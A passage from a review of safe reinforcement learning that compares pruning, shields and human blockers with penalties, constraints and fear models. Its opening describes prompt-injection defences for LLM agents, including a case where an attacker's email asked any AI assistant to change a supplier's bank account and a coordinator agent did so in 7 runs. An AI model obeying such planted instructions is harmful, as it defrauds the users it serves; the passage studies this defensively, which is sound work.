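In the main test, which used gpt-4o as the agent, the rules reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on the agent's ability to do its tasks, even though the test automatically approved every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the rules and the requests, no attack succeeded. A simpler defence that removed whole tools from the agent's list let more attacks through and blocked more legitimate work. With a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without any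 defence, and 0.5% succeeded with the rules.

Rules can also depend on where information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two such policies, both of which reduced the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark to below 1%. One, information-flow control, blocks calls with serious consequences once the agent has read untrusted text. This would stop the agent from paying a bill that arrived by email, even if the user had asked it to. The other policy checks where a call's arguments came from, so it can allow some of these calls.

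### What tool limits cannot express

A rule that checks only a tool call's name and arguments cannot determine whether the call is right. An agent with permission to approve invoices can approve a false one. A tool that runs any program the agent writes brings back the original problem, because its input can specify more actions than anyone could list. An agent's text can also cause harm, for instance if a hidden instruction makes the agent give its user false information. Shi and colleagues leave such attacks to other defences because the attacks involve no forbidden call.

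Limits on single agents can also miss what a team of agents can do together. Alhindi built a team that pays a company's suppliers. One agent reads the suppliers' emails, others check, approve and pay the invoices, and a coordinator manages the list of bank accounts. No single agent could do all three of reading untrusted text, seeing private data and changing records, but the agents could pass text to one another. An attacker's email asked any AI assistant that read it to change a supplier's bank account. In 23 of 40 runs this request reached the coordinator, and in 7 of those 23 the coordinator changed the account, using only calls it had permission to make.

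Alhindi had predicted this route before running the team, by tracing which agents could pass text to which others. The solution was to replace the agent that read the emails with a simple program that passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the attacker's request never reached any agent.

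## What do soft methods do instead?

Soft methods discourage risky actions without removing them. In the gamble from an earlier section, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 10 with probability 0.98 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.02. A pruner with a 1% threshold removes the risky action. With a soft method, whether the agent takes the risky action depends on how heavily the designers or the learning program penalize risk.

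### Penalties in the reward

The simplest soft method subtracts a penalty L from the reward when a catastrophe happens:

new reward = r − L × c

where c is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. In the gamble, the risky action is worth 9.8 − 0.02L, so a fully trained agent takes it if L is below 440 and avoids it if L is higher. An agent that is still exploring may take it at random, whatever the penalty.

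The designers need to know how large L has to be. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for a penalty that makes the best policy also the one with the lowest probability of catastrophe, whatever the other rewards are. They called it the Minmax penalty:

L = (R_max − R_min) × D / C

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest average episode length over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a state in which their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

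The formula compares the most reward an agent could gain by taking a risk with the smallest expected penalty it would incur. Switching to another policy can add at most about (R_max − R_min) × D in reward. If the switch also raises the probability of catastrophe by C, expected penalties rise by L × C. When L × C is larger than the possible gain, the extra reward can't offset the added penalty.

In the gamble, an episode lasts one step, so D is 1. The two policies differ in safety by 2 percentage points, so C is 0.02. If a catastrophe has a reward of 0 before the penalty, rewards range from 0 to 10. The formula then gives L = 10 × 1 / 0.02 = 500, so any penalty above 500 makes the safe action best.

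Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, but the gamble is a counterexample. A penalty of 450 already makes the safe action better, because it lowers the value of the risky action to 0.8. The definition of C must also leave out pairs of policies that are equally safe in every state. Otherwise C could be zero and the penalty infinite, since two routes around a lava pit can be equally safe.

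In one of the paper's examples, the formula is exact. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the agent can reach the goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one. If entering the unsafe state is penalized no more than any other step, the agent goes there because the episode ends sooner. Here D is 2, C is 1, and rewards range from −1 to 0, so the penalty has to be larger than 2.

### Why very large penalties disturb learning

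A designer who is unsure about L might choose a very large number. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested a range of penalties in a lava gridworld where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Agents trained with small penalties often ended up in the lava, but training took longer with large ones.

The gamble shows one reason. With a penalty of 500, the risky action is worth −0.2 on average, 1.2 less than the safe action. But a single attempt brings either +10 or −500, so the average over a few attempts is a poor estimate of the action's value. The agent needs about 3,500 attempts before the typical error of its average falls to 1.2, the difference it has to detect.

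When a danger is rarer, the penalty has to be larger and the agent receives it less often. Suppose the risk is 0.02% instead of 2%. C is then a hundred times smaller, so the formula gives a penalty of 50,000. The agent receives +10 on almost every attempt and −50,000 about once in 5,000 attempts. It needs about 500,000 attempts to reach the same accuracy, and about 100 of them end in catastrophe.

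*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) points out that a large but finite penalty for dead ends can also make a dangerous state look worse than a dead end, even when the goal is still reachable. Suppose the only action in a state costs 2 and leads to a dead end 99% of the time and to the goal otherwise. If a dead end costs 100, this state has an expected cost of 2 + 99 = 101, so an agent would choose to enter the dead end directly. A penalty above 200 solves the problem here. If the chance of reaching the goal were 0.1%, the penalty would have to be above 2,000, so no single number is large enough for every environment.

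### Learning the penalty

Calculating C and D requires knowing the outcomes of every possible policy, which is impractical in all but the smallest environments. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore let the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. The program records the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the program replaces the reward with the negative of this penalty.

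The estimate leaves out C, which is correct only if the environment has no randomness. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the estimate to adapt when there is randomness, because accidents lower the agent's value estimates and so widen the difference. In the lava gridworld, the penalty grew as they made the agent's moves more random.

The penalty would not grow to the 440 needed in the gamble. The safe action always gives a reward of 1, so a Q-learning agent that starts with estimates of zero never values the state below zero. The highest reward is 10, so the penalty stops growing at 10, and the agent keeps taking the risky action.

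The method also covers only catastrophes that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that it makes agents very risk-averse, and that designers may want a smaller penalty for breaking a vase than for hitting a baby.

### Limiting the average cost

Constrained optimisation replaces the fixed penalty with a limit. The designers define a cost, such as 1 for each catastrophe, and the agent has to solve this problem:

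maximise the expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

A common way to solve it uses a multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable penalty. The agent maximises return − λ × cost. After each batch of episodes, the program compares the average cost with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (average cost − d))

Suppose the limit in the gamble is d = 0.01, or one catastrophe per 100 episodes, and λ is currently 400. The risky action is worth 9.8 − 0.02 × 400 = 1.8, so the agent takes it every time. A batch of 1,000 episodes contains about 20 catastrophes, so the average cost is 0.02. With a step size of 5,000, the new multiplier is

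400 + 5,000 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 450

The risky action is now worth 0.8, so the agent switches to the safe one. The next batch has no catastrophes, and the multiplier falls back to 450 + 5,000 × (0 − 0.01) = 400. The agent then switches to the risky action again.

Averaged over many batches, the catastrophe rate is exactly 1%, but in half of the batches it is 2%. An agent that can mix its actions may instead settle at λ = 440, where both actions are equally good, and take each half the time. This is the coin toss shown earlier to be the best policy under a 1% limit. In effect, the program calculates the penalty from the limit, so the designers don't have to guess it.

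### Why a limit on the average permits violations

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over episodes, so a single episode can far exceed it. A robot allowed an average of one collision per episode can satisfy the limit with 99 collision-free episodes and one episode with 100 collisions. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) cites an earlier survey that distinguishes cumulative constraints, such as this one, from instantaneous constraints. A pruner enforces an instantaneous constraint because it tests every action separately.

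The limit also doesn't hold while the multiplier is still too low. If λ starts at 0 in the gamble, each batch raises it by about 50. The agent first prefers the safe action after nine batches, when λ passes 440. By then it has had about 180 catastrophes in 9,000 episodes. A larger step size would shorten this phase but make the multiplier swing more widely afterwards and react more strongly to chance.

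Setting the limit to zero does not remove the problem. The average cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier never falls, and it rises only when catastrophes happen. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested two constrained methods with a limit of zero on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching obstacles. One used a multiplier, and the other, constrained policy optimization, tries to keep every policy update within the limit. A collision ended the episode with a reward of −1.

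After training, both constrained methods still failed fairly often, as did an ordinary algorithm without a limit. They had learned short, risky routes that earned a lot of reward but often ended in a collision. The learned Minmax penalty led to far fewer failures but a lower return. The constrained methods may have failed so often partly because a collision ended the episode, so they never received more than one unit of cost per episode. They would have more to learn from in tasks where costs build up over an episode.

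### Fear of states near a catastrophe

A penalty works only as long as the agent remembers it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that deep Q-learning agents can forget catastrophes, just as safety critics can. These agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. Once an agent behaves well, newer experience pushes the old catastrophes out of the buffer. Its value estimates for the dangerous actions can then rise until it repeats the catastrophe, after which it learns to avoid it and forgets again. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, because the agent forgets that too.

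Their remedy is a second network, the fear model F. It estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. When a catastrophe happens, the program puts the states just before it in a danger buffer, which it never empties. Other states go into a safe buffer. Each training batch for the fear model takes half its examples from either buffer. The agent's Q-values then move towards

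r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − w × F(s′)

where w, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. The program raises w gradually from zero, because large values made training unstable when they applied from the start.

To apply this to the gamble, suppose the risky action takes the agent onto a ledge, where it either collects 10 or falls. The agent pays w × F(ledge) when it steps onto the ledge, and another w if it falls. Without discounting, the risky action is worth

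9.8 − 0.02w − w × F(ledge)

If F were the true risk of 2%, the agent would take the risky action as long as w was below 220. But the balanced training batches make F much higher, as oversampling does for safety critics. If the agent has tried both actions equally often, and we ignore the starting state, the ledge makes up the whole danger buffer and about half of the safe buffer. An accurate classifier therefore gives the ledge a score of about 67%, and the agent avoids it once w is above about 13. If only a tenth of the agent's stored attempts were risky, the score would be 91%, although the true risk would still be 2%.

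### What fear costs the best policy

Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward fear can cost. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states. Then an agent that learns the best policy with the fear penalty has

loss in average reward per step ≤ w × ε

The original best policy would lose at most w × ε per step in fear penalties. The policy that is best with the penalty must earn at least as much after penalties, and its true reward is no lower than its reward after penalties. Its true reward is therefore at most w × ε per step below that of the original best policy. If w is 0.5 and ε is 1%, the difference is at most 0.005 per step.

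The limit is useful only when good behaviour stays away from danger. If a car must often drive close to pedestrians to get anywhere, ε is large and the limit guarantees little. The limit also applies only to lost reward, not to the number of catastrophes.

A second proof limits the loss caused by errors in the fear model. This limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, provided they come from the states the agent visits. As the agent's behaviour changes, the limit needs an extra term for the change in those states.

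### Experiments with fear

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the forgetting. The player stands on a hill that rises to the right. Each move is a small step left or right, with some random noise. The reward is the player's height, but going over either edge is fatal. A good policy only has to turn back before the edge. The ordinary agent learned this quickly, but later switched to always moving right and fell off. All the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs of the game.

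In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, results depended on the fear radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model detected danger only during the last five moves, too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 worked better because it gave the agent time to react. Agents that replayed stored catastrophes more often, but had no fear model, did no better than the ordinary agent.

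Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agents with fear scored higher and died less often. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent scored no points in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with fear improved rapidly. In Seaquest, the agent with fear scored higher but died about as often as the ordinary one. They suggest that it may have learned to trade lives for points. A soft method allows this trade because fear is only one term in a sum.

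These results come from an early deep Q-learning algorithm, so they don't show how often current agents forget. Researchers are still working with the idea. For example, *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) draws on how memories of past danger shape fear in the brain.

### Capping the probability of an action

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and limit how often the agent tries a risky action. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) proposed one such limit, which they called security, in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. If an action leads to a dead end with probability p, a secure exploration policy chooses it with probability at most 1 − p.

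The agent doesn't know p, so it learns a function q, which is minus the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending. Fatemi and colleagues later reused this function, and the cap based on it, for hospital treatments:

probability of choosing a in s ≤ 1 + q(s, a)

If an action leads to a dead end with probability p, its q is at most −p, because every dead end has a value of −1. The cap is then at most 1 − p, as security requires. This works for any exploration method, and nobody has to know where the dead ends are.

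*Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application by two of the paper's four authors, gives further conditions for learning the task itself. In a finite environment, Q-learning still finds the correct values for the task if the capped agent keeps visiting every state that is not a dead end. It can ignore the dead ends because, by definition, they contain no reward.

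A simple way to explore under the cap is to choose each action with a probability proportional to its cap:

probability of a = (1 + q(s, a)) / Σ (1 + q(s, b)), summed over all actions b

In the gamble, q is −0.02 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one. The agent takes the risky action with probability 0.98 / 1.98 = 49.5%, compared with 50% if it chose at random, so the cap has almost no effect when the risk is small. The table compares the cap with other methods as the risk of the action with a reward of 10 increases.

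| Risk of the risky action | Pruner with a 1% threshold | Penalty of 100, fully trained agent | Probability cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Permits it | Always takes it | At most 99.5% |
| 2% | Removes it | Always takes it | At most 98% |
| 50% | Removes it | Never takes it | At most 50% |
| 100% | Removes it | Never takes it | 0% |

The cap in the last row is equivalent to pruning. With a 50% cap, the agent may still take the risky action half the time, which would cause a catastrophe on a quarter of its visits.

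Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri also describe a version that removes actions outright when their q falls below a threshold. They prove that in a finite environment some threshold separates actions that are certain to lead to a dead end from all the others, however long the dead end lasts. But if another action leads to a dead end 99.9% of the time, the threshold has to lie between −1 and −0.999, and learned estimates are rarely that accurate.

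The caps can also be impossible to satisfy. If a state has only two actions, with risks of 80% and 90%, their caps are 20% and 10%, but their probabilities must add up to 100%. The formula then gives them probabilities of 67% and 33%, well above their caps. A pruner has the same problem when no action passes its test.

### The bridge effect

Fatemi and colleagues designed the cap mainly to speed up exploration in environments with many dead ends and distant rewards, a combination they called the bridge effect. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri define an environment as having a bridge effect if, for every N above 1, an agent that acts at random is more likely to enter a dead end than to reach a positive reward within N steps.

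The name comes from a game in which the agent must walk along a narrow bridge. Any step to the side is a dead end, but the agent does not learn this at once because it first falls for a random number of steps, during which its actions make no difference. If each random step had a one-half chance of leaving the bridge, an agent would cross an 11-step bridge about once in 2,000 attempts and a 25-step bridge about once in 34 million.

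Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri compared the capped random walk with three common exploration methods, including epsilon-greedy. The common methods could need millions of episodes on bridges of up to 15 steps, while the capped agent learned to cross a bridge of 25 steps in fewer than 3,000. When a step makes the agent fall off the bridge, its estimate for that step moves towards −1, and it tries the step less and less often. It can then explore the steps that lead forward more often.

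Fatemi and colleagues adapted the method to deep networks and compared it with standard methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with a similar structure. Most early mistakes kill the character, and the first reward comes only after a long series of correct moves.

The bridge results show how fast the agent learns, not how safe it is during training. Every q starts at zero, so every cap starts at 100%, and the agent has to fall before it can learn to avoid falling. The cap also applies only to exploration. When the agent acts on what it has learned, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the gamble, that is the risky action if the reward contains no penalty.

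### Combining hard and soft parts

Designers can use a pruner for large risks and a penalty for small ones. Suppose the gamble has a third action that pays 100 with probability 0.7 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.3. The designers set the penalty L at 200, although 5,000 would be right. The third action then scores highest, at 70 − 60 = 10, compared with 5.8 for the action with a 2% risk and 1 for the safe action. A pruner with a 5% threshold removes the third action, which limits the harm from the wrong penalty.

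The penalty in turn makes up for a weakness of the pruner, which allows a small risk even when the agent gains little by taking it. If the reward for taking the 2% risk were only 1.1 instead of 10, an agent with the pruner but no penalty would still take it, for an average gain of less than 0.1. With a penalty of 200, the agent would not take it.

Another option is to use penalties during training and a hard filter once the agent is deployed. The agent then experiences the danger itself and learns to avoid it, and the filter catches its remaining mistakes. This suits training in a simulator, where catastrophes do no harm, but not an agent that has to learn in the real world. Kushwaha and Biron stress that most real applications need safety during training as well, for instance when a drone explores unknown surroundings or people are nearby.

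An agent trained without the filter may also get stuck once the filter is added. Suppose it has learned to cross a bridge with a 2% risk, and a filter with a 1% threshold then removes that action. If the agent never practised a detour, it may wait at the bridge indefinitely. Kushwaha and Biron list such deadlocks among the open problems of filters based on barrier functions, which mathematically describe the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Training with the filter for at least the final stage would give the agent a chance to learn the detour.

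Some controllers combine hard and soft conditions in a single decision. Suppose a car must drive at no more than 8 m/s to stay safe but at least 10 m/s to arrive on time. No speed meets both conditions. If the controller treats the speed limit as hard and the arrival time as soft, it adds a slack variable δ, so that the second condition becomes

speed ≥ 10 − δ

and subtracts a penalty that grows with δ. The car then drives at 8 m/s, with δ = 2. Kushwaha and Biron describe controllers of this type, in which a barrier function expresses safety and a Lyapunov function measures how far the system still is from its target. Relaxing only the condition on the target keeps the two from conflicting, but the safety condition may still be impossible to meet by itself.

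Their article is a narrative review, so it includes no controlled test of which combination works best. Krasowski and colleagues came closer to one with experiments in which adding a penalty to replacement or projection improved the results on average.

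## Does pruning or a soft method do better when danger is rare?

A soft method learns about danger from catastrophes, so it learns little when they are rare. A pruner must pick out a few dangerous actions from a very large number of safe ones, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Which problem is worse depends mainly on where the pruner's safety test comes from and how much harm a false alarm does.

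### The arithmetic against penalties

Suppose an untrained agent causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 steps and needs about 100 examples before it reliably avoids the actions responsible. If a penalty is its only protection, it gets those examples by causing the catastrophes. This takes about

100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 steps

and 100 catastrophes. If the danger is ten times rarer, the agent still needs 100 catastrophes, but it takes 10 million steps to have them. If the designers stop training after one million steps, the agent has had only about 10 and goes into use without having learned to avoid the danger. A thousand robots with this policy, each taking 1,000 steps a day, would cause about 10 catastrophes a day.

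*BCPPO* (2026) points out that a careless agent may already meet a limit on average cost if it rarely does harm. Suppose about one in 100 of its episodes contains a catastrophe. A limit of one catastrophe per 50 episodes then gives it no reason to become safer. A stricter limit does, but the agent still has to learn from the few catastrophes it causes.

An agent that learns from a model of its environment may not react to a catastrophe at all. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The safe one has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The model's training data happen to contain no catastrophe, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both. With a multiplier λ, the agent scores the unsafe action at

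1 − λ × 0 = 1

Every real catastrophe raises λ, but the score stays at 1 and the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action until the model learns from the new data. A pruner using the same model would do no better, because the predicted cost would be 0 and the pruner would permit the action.

The argument against penalties fails if catastrophes during training are harmless, as in a simulator. It is also much weaker if the danger is common, because the agent then learns quickly. In the Catcher experiment, for example, the unpruned agent had almost caught up after 400,000 actions, and agents learned to cross the narrow bridge of the bridge effect in a few thousand episodes.

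Designers can also penalise a warning sign that is more common than the catastrophe. Suppose a car comes dangerously close to a pedestrian once in 100 steps and hits one once in 10,000. A penalty for near misses gives the agent about 100 examples for each collision. But the designers have to know which situations lead to collisions, and the agent can still accept the penalty to gain reward. When Dalal and colleagues compared such penalties with their safety layer, the penalised agents had violations at every margin tested.

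### The arithmetic against pruning

Now suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a pruner removes every dangerous action but also 1% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it removes the dangerous one and

0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100 safe ones

About 99% of the actions the pruner removes are therefore safe. Its false alarm rate would have to be 0.01% to produce only one false alarm per dangerous action.

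Many false alarms barely reduce the agent's reward. If the agent has four actions in each state and the errors are independent, the pruner removes the best one on 1% of steps. If the second-best action earns 0.05 less, the average loss is 0.0005 per step. The pruner removes all four actions about once in 100 million steps.

The errors of a learned pruner are rarely independent, though. A classifier that mistakes a safe bridge for a dangerous one will probably do so every time the agent reaches it. If a task has only one solution, with 50 necessary moves, and the pruner permanently misjudges 1% of moves, the chance that it blocks the solution is

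1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Brorholt and colleagues observed a related problem with shields that learn probabilities from data. Their agent first found an imperfect route, which the shield's estimates made appear safer than less explored parts of the environment. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one might have existed. In an environment called Gravity, 99.2% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe without a shield. A shield given the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, but also lowered the reward from 30.4 to 19.9. A robust shield that learned the probabilities reduced unsafe episodes to zero, but the reward fell to −2.6.

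Rarity does not matter if the pruner can calculate the danger exactly. The shield for the water tank prevents overflows without needing any examples of one, and it would work equally well if the agent came near the limit only once a year. Designers can also reduce false alarms by using a learned test only where danger is possible. If they know that only 100 of the 10,000 actions are near a hazard, applying a test with a 1% false alarm rate to those 100 produces about one false alarm for the one dangerous action.

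Whether an imperfect pruner is worth having depends on the relative cost of its errors. Let p be the share of the agent's proposed actions that are dangerous, m the share of those that the pruner misses, and f the share of safe actions that it removes. If a catastrophe costs K and a false alarm costs c on average, pruning is better than no protection when

p × (1 − m) × K > f × c

This assumes that every dangerous action causes a catastrophe and that nearly all actions are safe. With p at one in 10,000, m at 10% and f at 1%, a catastrophe has to be at least 111 times as harmful as a false alarm for pruning to be worthwhile. If danger is ten times rarer, the ratio has to be at least 1,111. If the harm is 5,000 for a catastrophe and 0.05 for a false alarm, the ratio is 100,000, and pruning is worthwhile as long as at least about one action in nine million is dangerous.

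The calculation takes the pruner's error rates as given, but a learned pruner also needs examples to learn from. Unlike a penalised agent, it can get these examples without a catastrophe if a person stops each dangerous action in time and a program records what the person did.

### Human blocking in three Atari games

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tried this in the Atari games Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so they chose an event in each game to treat as one. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level.

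For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action, a safe action replaced it, and the agent received a penalty. A program recorded each situation, the agent's proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. The researchers then trained a neural network called the Blocker to imitate these decisions. The Blocker took over from the person while the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

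The Blocker gives each action a score and blocks those above a threshold. To avoid missing dangers, the researchers suggest starting with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. This works if the game leaves the agent enough other options.

The experiments compared the method with an agent that had the same human oversight at first, but afterwards received only a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not be that large and the comparison is less fair.

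Agents with the Blocker had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The penalised agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but in all three games their catastrophe rate levelled off above zero. The agents with the Blocker also improved faster and earned more reward.

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents with different networks and a different learning algorithm, and even by an agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It needed no new human labels for any of them.

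These catastrophes were easy to prevent because Saunders and colleagues chose only ones that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so the overseer did not have to plan ahead. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

### Why the penalised agent kept failing

The penalised Pong agent had received large penalties for entering the zone, yet it kept going back. This might be because its policy chose actions at random, or because it had forgotten the penalties. To find out, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the agent with the Blocker attempted catastrophes, which it could do safely. They switched the randomness and the learning on and off separately.

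| Policy | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | On | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 |
| Random | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone did not help. Turning off learning cut the attempts by three quarters for the random policy and to zero for the deterministic one. Continued training therefore made the agent worse at avoiding the zone, which strongly suggests forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

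If designers stop training once the agent behaves well, it can't adapt to anything new. When learning continued, the trained agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames. Without a Blocker, that rate would lead to about 1,000 catastrophes over 100 million frames.

The algorithms in this experiment are old, but newer ones can also forget. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization showed signs of forgetting earlier tasks after switching to a new one. Agents trained with soft actor-critic, which learns from a store of past experience, kept their skill as long as the store still held enough old examples.

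Once the agent stops causing catastrophes, new steps gradually replace the examples of them in the replay buffer. If one step in 10,000 was a catastrophe, a buffer of one million steps holds about 100 examples, and all of them are gone after another million steps without a catastrophe.

Several methods keep using the rare examples, as the fear model of Lipton and colleagues did. *Learning From Failures* (2026) stores the last steps before each fall or collision and uses them to steer a robot away from similar actions. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replays rare, extreme outcomes more often, and had substantially fewer violations during training than other soft methods. These methods weaken the argument that penalised agents forget, but the agent must still experience the first catastrophes itself unless someone supplies examples.

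### Road Runner and the dangers a classifier misses

The Blocker was less successful in Road Runner, where the agent can die in more varied ways. The first version worked well early in training. After about 16 million frames, the agent found situations that the Blocker misclassified, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it.

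| Oversight | Deaths per frame | Deaths per million frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| First Blocker | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| Blocker after relabelling | 0.0001 | 100 |

The corrected Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 50 compared with no oversight, but the agent still died once in 10,000 frames, the same rate as the untrained agent in the argument against penalties. A pruner that misses some dangers can therefore allow catastrophes as often as a rare danger causes them without a pruner.

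The change during training also shows why a fixed miss rate, like m in the formula above, can be misleading. If a missed danger leads to more reward, the agent will learn to seek it out, and a mistake that was rare in the test data will become common. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the human do further rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes.

### How rare danger multiplies the labour

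The human overseer has to watch many safe frames to see a few dangerous ones. Saunders and colleagues calculate the total time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each dangerous one, and N is the number of dangerous observations the classifier needs. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was dangerous, and 120 dangerous ones were enough. This gives

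0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds

or a little over four hours. The ratio was low because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with such a well-behaved agent, the same 120 examples would have taken

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds

or about 110 days of watching without a break. The concept to learn, that the paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen, would have been no harder. For the example of one catastrophe in 10,000 steps and 100 examples, the formula gives about nine days.

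Testing a classifier is equally slow when danger is rare. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of dangers, designers must test it on about 300 dangerous examples and find no misses. With ρ at 100,000, a person would need about 280 days to collect those examples.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is harder still, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it can fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching the agent for that long would take at least a year, and concluded that their method would not scale to such games.

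"Trial without Error" proposes training an agent to seek out catastrophes so that a human overseer sees them more often. If this lowered ρ, the ratio of all observations to catastrophes, to 10, the overseer would need 16 minutes to collect the 120 examples for Pong. Later researchers did something similar when they steered robots into obstacles for Recovery RL or started episodes close to a hazard. Seeking out danger requires a place where catastrophes do no harm or a person who can stop them in time. The examples also have to resemble the dangers the real agent will encounter.

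Another proposal is to let the overseer stop watching while the agent is far from any danger. The program that decides when to call the overseer back must then catch every new kind of danger, so it has to be as reliable as the classifier it helps to train.

### Other comparisons with the same safety test

The Atari agents differed only in what happened after the period of human oversight, but the penalised agents had to recognise danger without the Blocker's help. *Learning When to Act* (2026) uses the same safety check for the hard and soft methods. Its agents decide how long a control system can wait before its next update, and a program checks whether the system would still be safe one step ahead. The hard method overrides any choice that fails the check, so it is a form of replacement. The soft method subtracts a penalty for those choices, with a multiplier that rises when violations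 are too frequent.

On a simulated quadrotor, the hard method had no violations, while the best version of the penalised agent had them about 35% of the time, rising to 59% by the end of training. Across the three environments tested, the penalised agents also chose waits 21% to 52% shorter, apparently because they had to leave themselves a margin. With violations this frequent, the experiment supports hard methods where danger is common rather than rare.

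The lava gridworld of Pranger and Könighofer is weaker evidence against penalties than it appears. The unpruned agent lost only 1 point each time it slipped into the lava, as much as it earned for reaching the goal. A larger penalty might have made it slip in less often.

### Removing or reweighting with the same critic

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing pruning with a soft method. It keeps the agent and the safety critic the same and changes only the rule for using the critic's estimates. The agent's network no longer changes after training, but the agent adapts to a new task by taking its earlier attempts into account.

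Each episode has a cost budget. Let B be the part of the budget that is left, π(a) the agent's own probability for action a, and C(a) the total future cost that the critic predicts after that action. To be cautious, C(a) is the highest estimate from four critics. The soft rule gives each action the weight

w(a) = π(a) × exp(−max(0, C(a) − B))

and the hard rule gives it

w(a) = π(a) if C(a) ≤ B, and 0 otherwise

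The program then divides the weights by their sum to get probabilities. If no action passes the hard rule, it takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. The table shows an example with a remaining budget of 5.

| Action | Agent's probability | Predicted cost | Soft rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 81.4% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 6 | 18.0% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 9 | 0.6% | 0% |

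When actions are continuous, the program draws eight candidates from the agent's policy, gives them equal starting weights, and applies the rule to them. In the experiments, it also multiplied the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, which made both rules more lenient.

How strongly the soft rule discourages actions that risk a rare catastrophe depends on the cost assigned to the catastrophe. Suppose that cost is 1 and no budget is left. An action with a 2% risk has a predicted cost of 0.02, so it keeps 98% of its weight under the soft rule. Even an action that is certain to cause the catastrophe keeps 37%. If the designers set the cost at 1,000 instead, the 2% risk has a predicted cost of 20, and the action's weight falls to about two billionths of the original. The hard rule removes both actions in either case. Designers using the soft rule therefore have to choose the cost of a catastrophe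 as carefully as they would choose a penalty.

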